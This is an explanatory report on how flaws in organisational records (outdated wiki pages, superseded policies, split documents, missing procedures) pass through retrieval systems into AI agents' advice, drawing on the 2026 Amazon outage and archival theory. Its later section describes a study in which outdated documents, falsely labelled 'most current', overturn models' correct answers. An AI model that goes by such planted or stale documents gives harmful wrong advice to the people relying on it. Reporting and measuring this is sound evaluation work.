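# How Flaws in an Organization's Records Propagate into AI Agents' Recommendations

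## How an organization's records reach an AI agent's advice

Companies, public bodies and other organizations increasingly let AI systems search their internal files and use what they find to advise staff or customers. These files range from formal policies to chat messages. Some are out of date, incomplete or inconsistent with each other, and some reflect the prejudices of whoever compiled them. When an AI system draws on a flawed file, the flaw can pass into its advice, often in fluent prose that gives the reader no hint of a problem. Archivists have long studied what makes a record trustworthy and which records are worth keeping, and much of their thinking applies to this use.

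In March 2026, an engineer in Amazon's retail business followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Accounts differ on how much this mattered. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, relays the Financial Times' reporting that four high-severity incidents hit the retail website in a single week, and that one of them locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices for six hours. The Financial Times also reported that an internal document for a review meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this line disappeared before the meeting.

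Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It called the cause of that one incident "unrelated to AI", saying that an engineering team had made a user error and that the company's own systems had let the effects spread too far. Roytburg quotes the company as blaming advice that "an agent inferred" from the wiki, and Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* attributes the same words to a spokesperson, but the statement on Amazon's own site uses the words "an AI tool inferred".

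The week's losses cannot all be attributed to one wiki page. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported figures of 120,000 lost orders for an outage on March 2 and 6.3 million for another on March 5, but Amazon describes the outages as separate and unrelated and does not identify which one involved the wiki. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, notes that Amazon had blamed "a software code deployment" for an outage earlier that month that drew more than 22,000 user reports. The undisputed facts are that a tool drew a conclusion from an outdated page, an engineer acted on that conclusion, and other systems let the mistake spread.

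### Records, agents and recommendations

ISO (2016), the international standards body, defines records in ISO 15489-1 as information that an organization or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, to meet legal obligations or to do business. Signed contracts and support tickets qualify. Wiki pages fit less well, because ISO distinguishes records from other information by their role as evidence and their reliance on metadata (information about a document, such as its author and date), and many wiki pages have little of either. But a search tool that covers the wiki and the contract archive treats both as text to match, so a broad sense of "record" that includes wiki pages is more useful for discussing AI advice.

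The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record?* divides a record into content, context and structure. For a set of minutes, the content is the text; the context covers who wrote it, which business process produced it and how it relates to other records; and the structure is the format and how it appeared to users. Search systems for AI handle content well but can easily lose context and structure.

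In records management, ISO applies the word "agent" to a person, workgroup or organization responsible for creating or managing records, and extends it to software that routinely does such work. AI researchers use the word differently, and not all in the same way. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, found that some authors use "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require that it use tools, make plans or control the course of its own work. Control matters most for records, because it determines whether the model or a fixed program picks the documents. An agent in this sense is a language model that chooses its own searches and tool calls over several steps before it answers or acts. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe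 an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe recommendations as suggestions to users for specific actions, products or services, based on data about those users or other inputs. They treat a recommendation as a decision once a system applies it automatically. In the Amazon case, a person decided whether to act on the recommendation.

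### From document to answer

A language model's training data ends at some date and seldom includes a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around both limits by having the model answer from documents that a search step adds to its prompt.

Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. Software extracts the text from the files and splits it into passages. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest passages of 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that overlap by 10 to 15 percent, so that text at a boundary keeps some of its surroundings. They also advise keeping headings and timestamps attached. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the results.

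When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that ranks stored passages by relevance, compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d, commonly by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so that only direction counts. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The retriever sorts the passages by score and passes on the top few, a number engineers call k. Many systems first have a slower, more accurate model reorder the candidates. The sample program in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook, for example, fetches 200 and keeps eight. The software then inserts the selected passages into the prompt next to the question, and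 the language model writes an answer from them. In this basic form, as Weber points out, the language model has no part in retrieval and works with whatever the search returns.

An invented example shows how this affects the use of an outdated document. An employee asks, "What is the hotel limit for a trip to Leeds?" Only three passages in the company's files are even loosely related to the question, and the system gives the agent the two it ranks highest.

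| Passage | Score | Status | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel policy, 2022: "Staff may claim up to £110 a night for hotels." | 0.82 | Outdated | Yes |
| Travel policy, 2026: "The ceiling for overnight accommodation is £150." | 0.81 | Current | Yes |
| Guide to booking train tickets | 0.64 | Current | No |

The outdated passage ranks first, by a hundredth of a point, because it shares the word "hotel" with the question. The ranking is correct by topic. But the formula uses only the wording of the question and the passage, so the old passage's score did not change when the new policy replaced it. Adding the year to a passage would shift its vector a little, as any other words would, but the formula does not raise a passage's score for being more recent or more accurate. The model may still answer £150, especially if the dates were kept when the documents were split. If the system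 had passed on only one passage, the current figure would not have reached the prompt.

Margins this small are plausible in company files, which tend to cover the same few subjects. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, generated about 500,000 documents for a fictional software company. The average cosine similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83. It was also 0.83 in real files from Onyx, the company behind the benchmark, but 0.69 in a collection of web pages. These figures compare documents with each other, not with questions, and Onyx is a single company, so they are better evidence that company documents tend to be similar than they are for any particular score. Still, such similarity makes it harder for a retriever to separate the right passage from its neighbours.

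### Searching more than once

Basic RAG searches once, whereas an agent can read the results, reword the query and search again, or switch from the document store to a database. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) contrasts basic RAG's static sequence with a dynamic one that adapts to the complexity of each question, but observes that many agentic products still use the same search method as basic RAG. In those products, an agent runs the same similarity ranking each time it repeats the search.

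Repeated search gives an agent a chance to correct a bad first result, but it also lets that result shape every later query. For the employee going to Leeds, the agent might notice the date on the 2022 policy, look for a later version and settle on £150. It might instead search for an expenses form named in the 2022 policy and find three more documents from the same year, all in agreement with one another.

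Not all agents search by vectors. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared vector search with grep, a command that finds exact strings of text, on 116 questions about past conversations. Grep generally led to more accurate answers, although the scores also depended heavily on the harness around the model. However, exact matching would not have helped with the hotel question. A search for "hotel" finds the 2022 policy but misses its replacement, which uses the term "overnight accommodation" instead.

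### Where a flaw can enter or grow

A flaw can enter or get worse at five points: when someone creates a record, while the organization keeps it, when the retriever selects from it, when the model reads it, and when someone acts on the model's answer.

A record can be wrong from the start, as when someone types £110 instead of £150 or writes up only half of what a meeting agreed. ISO treats making records and protecting them afterwards as separate tasks. That distinction is useful here because an accurate record can become wrong later without anyone changing it. For example, a travel policy that was correct in 2022 may now be out of date.

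Misplaced files, conflicting copies, and the volume of informal messages can cause problems, as age can. To imitate real company files, Sun and colleagues moved some of their documents into plausible but wrong folders and made near-copies of others with particular facts changed. Their collection holds 395,000 chat and e-mail documents and 5,000 from the curated company wiki, a 79-to-1 ratio they chose because informal channels produce much more text. When someone corrects a wiki page, the messages in which colleagues repeated the old rule remain unchanged.

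Even when a record is accurate, retrieval can lose part of it. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those used in industry and catalogued 16 kinds of error, each with a real example. In one, the step that splits documents into passages cut off the sentence saying that a holiday company had launched an online booking platform, and the system answered that the documents did not specify the platform. In another, the passage explaining why the Philippines has so many typhoons called it only "the country", so the retriever scored the passage too low to pass on. The same errors can separate an exception from its rule, or a withdrawal notice from the page it withdraws.

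Errors can next arise when the model reads the retrieved records, and there is decent evidence that they often do. *TaSR-RAG* (2026), which tests a research system that answers a question in several linked steps, reports a manual review of failures in which the search had found the right evidence. Of these, 64.5 percent arose after retrieval and reranking, when the model had to reason from the passages and construct an answer. The review excluded cases where the search itself failed, so it does not show how common those are. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) covers a wider range of failures in a sample of 100 failing answers. The relevant passage never reached the prompt in 19 percent of them, and 24 percent were incomplete, which matters in technical documentation because a short omission can change what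 the reader does.

The damage a wrong answer does depends on how the answer is used. Weber found that products sold as copilots typically ask the user to confirm each step, whereas newer products sold as agents plan and carry out several steps and show the user only the outcome. Confirmation gives the user a chance to catch an error like the £110 figure, but it is a weak safeguard if the user has no independent reason to doubt the figure. The Amazon engineer evidently did not catch the mistake. By Amazon's own account, its systems then let the error spread further than they should have, which is an ordinary engineering problem.

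### Carried-over flaws and invented errors

Some of such a system's wrong answers are not caused by the records. Leung and colleagues describe a question about a patient's medical history. The hospital records described someone who had been generally healthy before the current symptoms began, but the model's answer included a history of Parkinson's disease that appeared nowhere in the text it had received. Better record-keeping would not have prevented that error. In the hotel example, by contrast, a model that answers £110 has repeated its source accurately, so the source needs fixing.

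An error in the advice came from the record if correcting the record, and changing nothing else, would have made the advice right. If the record was already correct and its relevant part reached the model, the model introduced the error. Research on RAG has mostly been about errors inside the system. Leung and colleagues, for instance, explicitly exclude "faults in the corpus" from their catalogue of 16 kinds of error, so an answer of £110 would not count as any of them.

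When a document is missing, errors in the records are harder to tell apart from errors by the model, because the model has nothing to repeat and may make something up. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) tested a RAG assistant that helps engineers resolve failures in a large system of software and machinery, and counted an answer as wrong if it had nothing to do with the actual procedure. Wrong answers made up 8 percent of the total when the procedure was on file, the question was accurate and the context was supplied. The share rose to 72 percent when the procedure was missing, the question was inaccurate and no context was supplied.

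Those two figures come from cases that differ in three respects, so the gap between them overstates the effect of the missing document. A fairer comparison holds the question fixed. When either the question was accurate or the context was present, but not both, 36 percent of answers were wrong with the procedure on file, and between 52 and 68 percent were wrong without it. The model made up those wrong answers, but filing the procedure would have prevented many of them, so incomplete records are a cause of invented errors as well as a flaw in themselves.

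The Amazon incident is hard to classify for a different reason. Amazon says in both versions of its statement that the advice was "inferred" from the wiki, which could mean two things. The tool may have passed along an instruction from the page that was once correct, or it may have drawn a conclusion that the page never supported. Amazon adds that it has since "updated internal guidance", which may refer to the wiki page or to the rules for using the tool.

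## What makes a record trustworthy: provenance, authenticity and reliability

To judge how much the wiki page contributed to the Amazon incident, an investigator would need to know, besides what the page said, whether it was an official instruction or one engineer's notes, and whether its author was in charge of the procedure it described. Archivists ask such questions about the documents in their care, and their theory of why the answers matter is almost two centuries old. Its central idea is provenance, which means who made a record, as part of what activity, and who has held or changed it since.

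### From sorting by subject to sorting by source

Until the early nineteenth century, archivists sorted documents by subject, place or date, and mixed papers from different offices when that seemed convenient. Duchein (1983), in *Theoretical Principles and Practical Problems of Respect des fonds in Archival Science*, describes how the French Revolution brought royal charters, the records of the Paris law court and the papers of abbeys, ministries and exiled princes into one national archive. Its first two directors, Armand Camus and Pierre Daunou, treated all of it as a single collection and divided it into five parts, one of them for anything that looked historically interesting. Afterwards, nobody could tell which institution many of the documents had come from.

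In April 1841 the French interior ministry issued a circular, written by the historian Natalis de Wailly, that told provincial archivists to keep together all the documents that came from one body, family or individual. Such a group is called a *fonds*, and the rule became known as *respect des fonds*. The circular also warned against confusing an institution's own documents with documents that merely refer to it. A search engine that matches topics makes this mistake, since it can give the same score to a memo by the legal department and a complaint about the legal department.

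The Dutch archivists Muller, Feith and Fruin took up the French idea in their 1898 manual, which became the profession's standard text. Muller had attended seminars in Paris in 1873, and Horsman reports in *The Last Dance of the Phoenix* that the rule about respecting old fonds is marked as absolute in Muller's handwritten notes. The manual added a second rule, original order, which keeps the records inside a fonds in the arrangement their creator gave them.

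Horsman also shows that archivists in many parts of Europe kept different offices' papers apart before 1841, for practical reasons, without any theory. Original order was more controversial. Adolf Brenneke, who directed the Prussian privy archive in Berlin in the 1930s, believed that filing clerks had lost their old skills and that archivists should not preserve an arrangement full of mistakes. A company's shared drive raises the same difficulty, because its folders are evidence of how people worked but sometimes reflect only where someone saved a file in a hurry.

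The argument for both rules is that a document's meaning depends partly on the documents around it. Duchein repeats two examples from earlier archivists. A map kept with an exploring expedition's papers is evidence about the expedition, and it loses much of its interest if moved to a map collection. A newspaper cutting in a foreign ministry's archives gets its significance from the file an official kept it in. In a company, a page that reads "£90 per unit" records an agreed price if it is in a folder of signed contracts, but a price that was turned down if it is in a folder of rejected bids.

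Vector search groups passages by subject, whichever office wrote them, much as Camus and Daunou grouped documents. But they rearranged the documents themselves, whereas a search index adds a second arrangement and leaves the files where they were. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research, describes searching by content as a complement to the older methods of access by provenance and original order. Searching by content remains a complement only if each passage keeps a link to its file and a person or agent follows that link when it matters.

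### Provenance in computing

Computer scientists usually define provenance more narrowly, as the lineage of a single item from its source through each step of processing. Researchers who run long chains of calculations, for instance, record this lineage so that others can reproduce their results.

For the outdated travel policy in the hotel example, the lineage might show that the personnel office uploaded a file in 2022, one program extracted the text, another cut it into six passages, and the agent retrieved the third passage. Even if every entry were correct, the overseer would not learn from the lineage that the next file in the folder is a memo replacing the policy. An archivist would count that memo as part of the policy's context.

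Duranti and MacNeil contrast diplomatics, which dates from the seventeenth century and examines records individually, with archival science, which studies them in groups. An overseer checking whether an agent should have relied on a policy needs both, because a forged signature can be found by examining the document itself, but finding out whether the policy had been replaced requires looking at the records around it.

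### Four properties, and accuracy

ISO's standard for records management lists four properties of an authoritative record. The table paraphrases the 2001 edition, which Standards Malaysia's *Information and Documentation* (2009) reproduces unchanged. The 2016 edition, which Australia adopted as Standards Australia's *Information and documentation* (2017), keeps the same four.

| Property | ISO's test | Applied to the 2026 travel policy |
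|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Someone can prove that the record is what it purports to be, and that the stated person created or sent it at the stated time | It is the policy that the finance director issued in January 2026 |
| Reliability | People can trust the contents as a full and accurate account of the facts, and can depend on them in later business | It gives the limit the company adopted, with any exceptions |
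| Integrity | The record is complete and unaltered, and any authorized change is visible and traceable | No page is missing, and nobody has quietly changed the £150 |
| Usability | People can locate, retrieve, present and interpret the record | Staff can open it and see which other rules it belongs with |

The archival theorist Luciana Duranti uses stricter criteria for reliability. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), she says it depends only on whether the record has all the elements its type requires, such as a date and a signature, and how closely rules controlled its creation. Suppose a manager writes a memo to an employee. If the manager signs it and the records office routes it, the employee can safely act on what it states. If the manager e-mails the same text directly to the employee, with no copy to the records office and no acknowledgement, the employee should verify it first.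 Both memos are originals and both are authentic, but the first is more reliable.

Accuracy is separate from both reliability and authenticity, and means that what a record states is factually correct. *Authenticity or Bust* (Duncan, 2009) quotes Philip Jones, who helped to design the ISO standard, distinguishing accuracy from authenticity. Duranti's closest term to accuracy is "genuineness", meaning the truthfulness of the content. Duranti also observes that literate societies presume a record to be truthful when it is both reliable and authentic. This presumption is sensible for running an office, but any particular record can meet both conditions and still be false.

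Usage of these terms varies, even within InterPARES, a long-running research project on trustworthy digital records that Duranti co-directs. InterPARES's *What is an authentic record in the traditional environment* gives a working definition of "genuineness" that requires only that a record is truly what it purports to be. As a rule of thumb, it describes a reliable record as one whose content you can trust and an authentic record as "one whose provenance you can believe". InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* includes integrity in authenticity, defining an authentic record as one that is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption.

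Duncan finds ISO's definition of authenticity arbitrary, arguing that a record cannot be authentic merely because someone claims it is. This seems too harsh, since ISO asks for proof and not just a claim. But the definition doesn't specify how much proof is enough, and there may be very little proof for an ordinary wiki page.

### Three hard cases

In the first case, the finance director issues a memo in 2026 stating that the hotel limit is £110, having forgotten that the company raised it to £150. The memo is authentic and intact, because it is on the right form, dated and signed, and nobody has altered it since. It may also be reliable by Duranti's criteria, because the company followed its procedure for making memos. It is not reliable by ISO's criteria, because it states the limit inaccurately, but a reader who has only the memo cannot detect the error.

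An authentic record can therefore still be false, even if it is technically protected. Duranti points out that sealing or time-stamping an electronic message does not show how carefully it was written. A cryptographic signature on the finance director's memo would guarantee that an agent received "£110" unaltered, even if the figure was wrong.

Duranti argued that the ease of creating electronic records had produced the sloppiest record-making in history, so that such records might be authentic but were "certainly not reliable". The reasons given were that too many people and technologies were involved in the same transaction and that there were too many duplicates. Duranti offered no measurements to support this sweeping judgement, but both problems would be familiar to anyone who has searched a company's chat channels.

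In the second case, by contrast, the statement is true, but somebody has pasted it into a team's wiki as "Hotels: £150 a night", without a name, a date or a link. An agent that repeats it gives the right answer, but an overseer has no grounds for trusting that answer until someone finds the policy itself. The problem gets worse when the limit changes again, because nobody will know that this copy exists or who should correct it.

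However, a copy is sometimes more reliable than the original because of the procedure used to make it. Duranti gives the example of Roman towns, where officials transcribed private agreements into public registers under a public procedure. Similarly, a payroll system that takes the hotel limit from the signed policy through a controlled process may be a better source than the scanned policy in someone's inbox.

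In the third case, an employee drafts the 2026 policy with a limit of £140, and the company settles on £150 after comments. The draft stays in the folder. It is an authentic draft, but a reader who takes it for the policy is mistaken. Drafts are provisional, although Duranti allows that some official drafts, which are dated, initialled and subject to routine approval, are often as reliable as the final text. The safety of using a draft therefore depends on its status and on the reader knowing that status. In many files the only sign is the word "DRAFT" in the page header, and software that strips headers before indexing will remove it while leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

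### What splitting a document removes

The standard that Standards Malaysia reproduces sets out what must accompany a record's content. The record's structure should stay intact, the business process, date and participants should be apparent, and links should connect documents that are stored separately but together make up one record. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* warns that failing to maintain structure may impair both reliability and authenticity. This risk is relevant to RAG systems, which routinely split documents into passages.

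Suppose that in November 2025 a company's board receives a four-page paper comparing two proposed hotel limits. The third page, under the heading "Option B", contains the sentence "The ceiling for overnight accommodation rises to £175 from January." The board chooses option A, £150, and the minutes in the same folder record the decision. The software then splits the paper into pieces, separating the "Option B" heading from the sentence about the £175 ceiling.

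| | In the folder | In the passage alone | If the software attaches metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Named on page 1 | Lost | Survives, if the field holds the author and not whoever uploaded the file |
| Status | "For discussion", on page 1 | Lost | Survives only if someone recorded it |
| Date | November 2025, on page 1 | "January", with no year | Survives, though the upload date may take its place |
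| Neighbouring files | Minutes choosing option A | Lost | The folder's name survives, but the minutes do not enter the prompt |
| Purpose | Comparing two options | Lost with the heading | Hard to fit in a field, though "board paper" is a strong hint |

The surviving sentence is unaltered. On page 3 of the paper, it accurately described a proposal, but on its own it reads as a rule. A model that answers "£175" has not made up the figure, and nobody made a mistake in writing or filing the paper.

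Splitting affects ISO's four properties differently. The stored document remains authentic, but a reader can't check where a passage came from using the passage alone. Integrity suffers because ISO requires a record to be complete as well as unaltered. The evidence for reliability, such as a signature or an approval, is mostly on pages the model doesn't receive, so a chat remark and a formal policy can look alike in its input. The effect on usability is mixed because a sentence becomes easier to find but harder to interpret.

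Attaching the title, author, date and headings to every passage is therefore worth the extra text, and a link to the file lets an overseer see the original page. But software can only attach information that the organization recorded.

An agent that can open files has a further advantage over basic RAG, because it can read the whole board paper or list the folder and find the minutes. Whether it does so depends on its instructions and on whether it sees any reason to check, and the sentence about £175 doesn't give it one.

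### Provenance as social context

Since the late twentieth century, many archivists have thought that even a perfectly preserved fonds shows only part of a record's origin. Jennifer Douglas traces how provenance began as a way of organizing shelves, became a concept that tied a body of records to a single creator, and then widened to include the social and historical circumstances in which people make and keep records.

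Tom Nesmith's example is a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. In the older view, its provenance is Steinbruck and his employer, the North West Company. Nesmith adds the Aboriginal communities whose practice of writing on birchbark made such a journal possible, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that kept the journal, and the editors and translators who turned it into a book in 1999. Terry Cook applied similar thinking to archivists. In Cook's account, they once saw themselves as impartial guardians of evidence and came to recognize that they also help make a society's memory by choosing what to keep and how to describe it.

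Ordinary business records have this wider provenance too. The author field on an incident report names the engineer who wrote it, but it doesn't show that the template limited which causes the engineer could tick, that everyone involved knew who would read the report, or whether a manager asked for changes.

Research on AI training data has mostly adopted a narrower notion of provenance. A prominent example is the Data Provenance Initiative, in which Shayne Longpre and colleagues trace the sources and licences of training datasets. Its publications treat authenticity largely as a matter of lineage and tamper detection, and they discuss creators chiefly as artists and writers with rights to protect. Archivists object that this leaves out many of the people who shaped the data, such as the workers who labelled it and the people it describes. They also object that it encourages the belief that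 a completed form settles where the data came from, when someone still has to interpret what the form records.

The objection is fair, but it applies only partly to an organization's own files. Those files usually have a known creator, and someone investigating a wrong hotel limit needs the lineage first and may never need the social history. The social history is more useful for a performance review or a complaint log, where the circumstances of writing affect what the author wrote. University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026) summarizes Frances Corry's argument that archives could learn from the transparency practices AI researchers have developed for documenting datasets, which themselves owe something to archival theory.

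### When an archive answers questions

Some archives now offer RAG assistants, and historians have begun to object to how institutions present them. Finn and Khosrowi (2026), in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of "instant history"*, discuss several, including one at the National Library of Luxembourg and Archibot, the European Parliament's assistant, which uses Anthropic's Claude. The Parliament announced on its website that its historical archives "now speak directly to citizens" and suggested questions such as "What was the Maastricht Treaty?"

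Finn and Khosrowi argue that this language hides the many people who stand between an event and an answer about it. Officials decided what to write down, archivists decided what to keep, and others chose what to digitize. The assistant then selects again. In the European Parliament's archive, they write, each answer draws on at most ten documents from 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million, so 95 percent of the files could not contribute to any answer. One commenter on LinkedIn nevertheless praised Archibot for offering history that was "not intermediated". A few such comments show that the misunderstanding occurs, but not how common it is.

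The two authors see considerable value in using the tools to find material, because a question in ordinary language can bring together documents that share a theme but no keywords or catalogue tags. They object that the interfaces blur the distinction between finding documents and interpreting them. They suggest that archives state clearly which files an assistant covers and consider calling its output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. In a 1984 passage that opens CLIR's *The Archival Paradigm*, Cook similarly separated understanding records from the efficient retrieval of names, dates and subjects "devoid of context", though Cook thought such retrieval useful for many purposes.

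People misread documents long before AI assistants existed. Finn and Khosrowi accept this, but argue that the assistants make the problem worse because they are more opaque and more prone to error than the experts whose role they appear to take over. The argument about error will weaken as models improve. The point about selection applies however good the model is, because a model that reads ten documents perfectly still misses whatever is in the others.

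How far the warning applies inside a company depends on what someone asks. Duranti notes that a reliable certificate of citizenship can stand for the fact that the person is a citizen. An approved travel policy works in a similar way. The hotel limit is £150 because the company adopted a policy that set it, so an agent can report the figure. A report on why a website failed is different because it is someone's account of events that happened independently of it. The Financial Times reported that the line about AI-assisted changes disappeared from Amazon's review document before the meeting. If that is correct, an agent that later used the final version to answer a question about the outages would accurately repeat an authentic record, but its reader would have no way of knowing that an earlier version had named another factor.

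## Outdated records: when a document no longer applies

The 2022 travel policy in the hotel example was accurate until the company adopted another one.

### Old, unrevised and superseded

The word "outdated", usually applied to such documents and to the wiki in the Amazon incident, can mean three things. A record is old if someone made it long ago, unrevised if nobody has changed it since, and superseded if a later rule or fact has replaced it. Only being superseded makes a record wrong about the present. For example, an unrevised fire-safety rule from 2009 may still bind everyone in the building, while a memo from last month is void if another memo withdrew it yesterday.

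Computers log when someone created and last edited a file, but usually a person has to note that one record has replaced another. The edit date is a poor substitute for that note. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that most updates to web pages are minor, such as a corrected typo. These updates reset the "last updated" date without changing the substance.

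A new document can also replace only part of an old one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) uses the index of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. The index distinguishes a new standard that "obsoletes" an old one from one that "updates" it. An update amends part of the old standard and leaves the rest in force. Similarly, if a 2024 memo had raised the hotel limit for London only, the company's 2022 policy would still have governed a trip to Leeds.

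### Validity intervals

A record's validity interval is the period during which its content applies. If the interval starts at s and ends at e, the record governs an event at time t when

s ≤ t < e

The publication date is a separate fact. Suppose the two travel policies have these dates:

| | 2022 policy (£110) | 2026 policy (£150) |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | 10 March 2022 | 12 January 2026 |
| Applies to stays from | 1 April 2022 | 1 February 2026 |
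| Ceases to apply on | 1 February 2026 | Not yet known |

An employee who stayed in Leeds on 28 January 2026 and files the claim in March can receive £110, even though the company had issued the newer policy before the stay. Some records, such as temporary discounts, include an end date, but the 2022 policy could not because its author didn't know when the company would replace it. Someone has to add the end date to the old record later, or the agent has to infer it from the new one.

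Whether a record is superseded depends on the date of the events in question. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German law. In March 2017 a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without consulting a judge, although a judge is available. Today's statute would allow this, but the amendment took effect on 24 August 2017, so the earlier version applies and the order is unlawful.

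A document must also make clear which event its dates refer to. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests models on the transition to China's Civil Code. Disputes over facts from before the Code took effect generally fall under the old law. But if two parties signed a contract before that date and continued performing it afterwards, the Code governs disputes about the later performance. A travel policy is similarly ambiguous unless it specifies whether its dates apply to the booking, the stay or the claim.

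Lawyers have well-developed ways of recording when a document applies. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) lists enactment, amendment, repeal, validity intervals and "transaction-time records", which show when a system recorded a change rather than when the change took effect. Company repositories are usually less orderly. According to *GVD* (2026), they accumulate several versions of the same document, and staff need to know which version was in force, what replaced it and who approved the change.

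### How often an outdated document overturns a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured what happens when a model receives a document that used to be right. They collected 317 real reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. For each reversal, they prepared a question, the old and current answers, and two very short documents in the same format, one supporting each answer.

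Their main measure, P, is the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturns:

P = (answers that become wrong with the outdated document) / (answers that were correct without any document)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own, and 24 of those 80 answers become wrong once it sees the outdated documents. P is 24/80, or 30 percent. P excludes the 20 questions the model already got wrong, so it measures only the harm the documents do.

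The cleanest comparison covers medical questions and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When a neutral label gave only the document's year, P was 30 percent for Llama and 37 percent for Qwen. Ahmed and colleagues then added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, and P rose to 66 percent for Llama and 75 percent for Qwen. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

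Developers of RAG systems often tell the model to answer only from the documents provided, as Prior and colleagues did with legal texts. They do this with good reason, since an organization wants its agent to follow the travel policy rather than what the model learned about hotel prices in training. But the same instruction gives the agent less reason to reject a policy that has lapsed.

The models could use a current document well. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied one for the medical questions, six open models corrected 97 to 100 percent of the answers they had got wrong on their own. That test included the instruction to follow the document, so its results should be compared with the higher rates of 66 and 75 percent.

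The next table gives P for four open models in all four fields. The prompt included the instruction to follow the document and labelled the outdated document "most current".

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

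The larger models were not consistently safer, and they did worse in medicine. Each figure is based on 37 to 75 questions, so small differences mean little, but all four models were most vulnerable in medicine.

GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without help, but an outdated document overturned 74 of those answers. Ahmed and colleagues do not say which prompt this run used. The standard prompt in their appendix calls the document "most current" and tells the model to follow it. If GPT-5.5 received that prompt, as seems likely, the false label and the instruction contributed heavily to the 74 failures. No neutral-prompt result is available for comparison. In the other fields, where samples were smaller, the outdated document overturned 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

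Asking a model whether a document is out of date does not solve the problem. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated medical documents "uncertain". Yet when the prompt told it to follow the documents, it answered 36 of 49 questions wrongly where it had given the document that label. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated documents "superseded", but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so the label was a weak sign that a document was outdated.

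P is less informative about company files because it counts only questions that the model can answer unaided, and no model learns a private company's hotel limit in training. An agent that receives only the 2022 policy has no correct answer for the document to overturn. To tell that the policy is outdated, it needs the document's metadata or other records, ideally the 2026 policy. Even the 2026 policy may not be enough, since *HoH* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found that outdated text could mislead models when current text was also available.

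### Dates alone and a stated end

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can detect that a document has lapsed. They tested each of 50 reversals with a documented end date twice, using the same document, question and answer options. They changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, once to a date inside the validity interval and once to a date after it.

Their measure, G, is the share of old answers while the document is valid minus the share afterwards. If a model gives the old answer to 48 of 50 questions at the earlier date and 42 of 50 at the later one, G is 0.96 − 0.84 = 0.12. A perfect model scores 1. Models that always follow the document and models that always ignore it both score 0, so G and P are more informative together.

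| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With only the dates, the two large models switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. With a prompt that stated when the document stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50. The small models improved much less.

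Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have the temporal information but do not reliably use it, which is too harsh for the dates-only condition. Even a careful person who did not know the history could not tell from a document dated 2015 and a question dated 2024 that the rule changed in 2021. The result is better evidence that publication dates are not enough than that models reason poorly.

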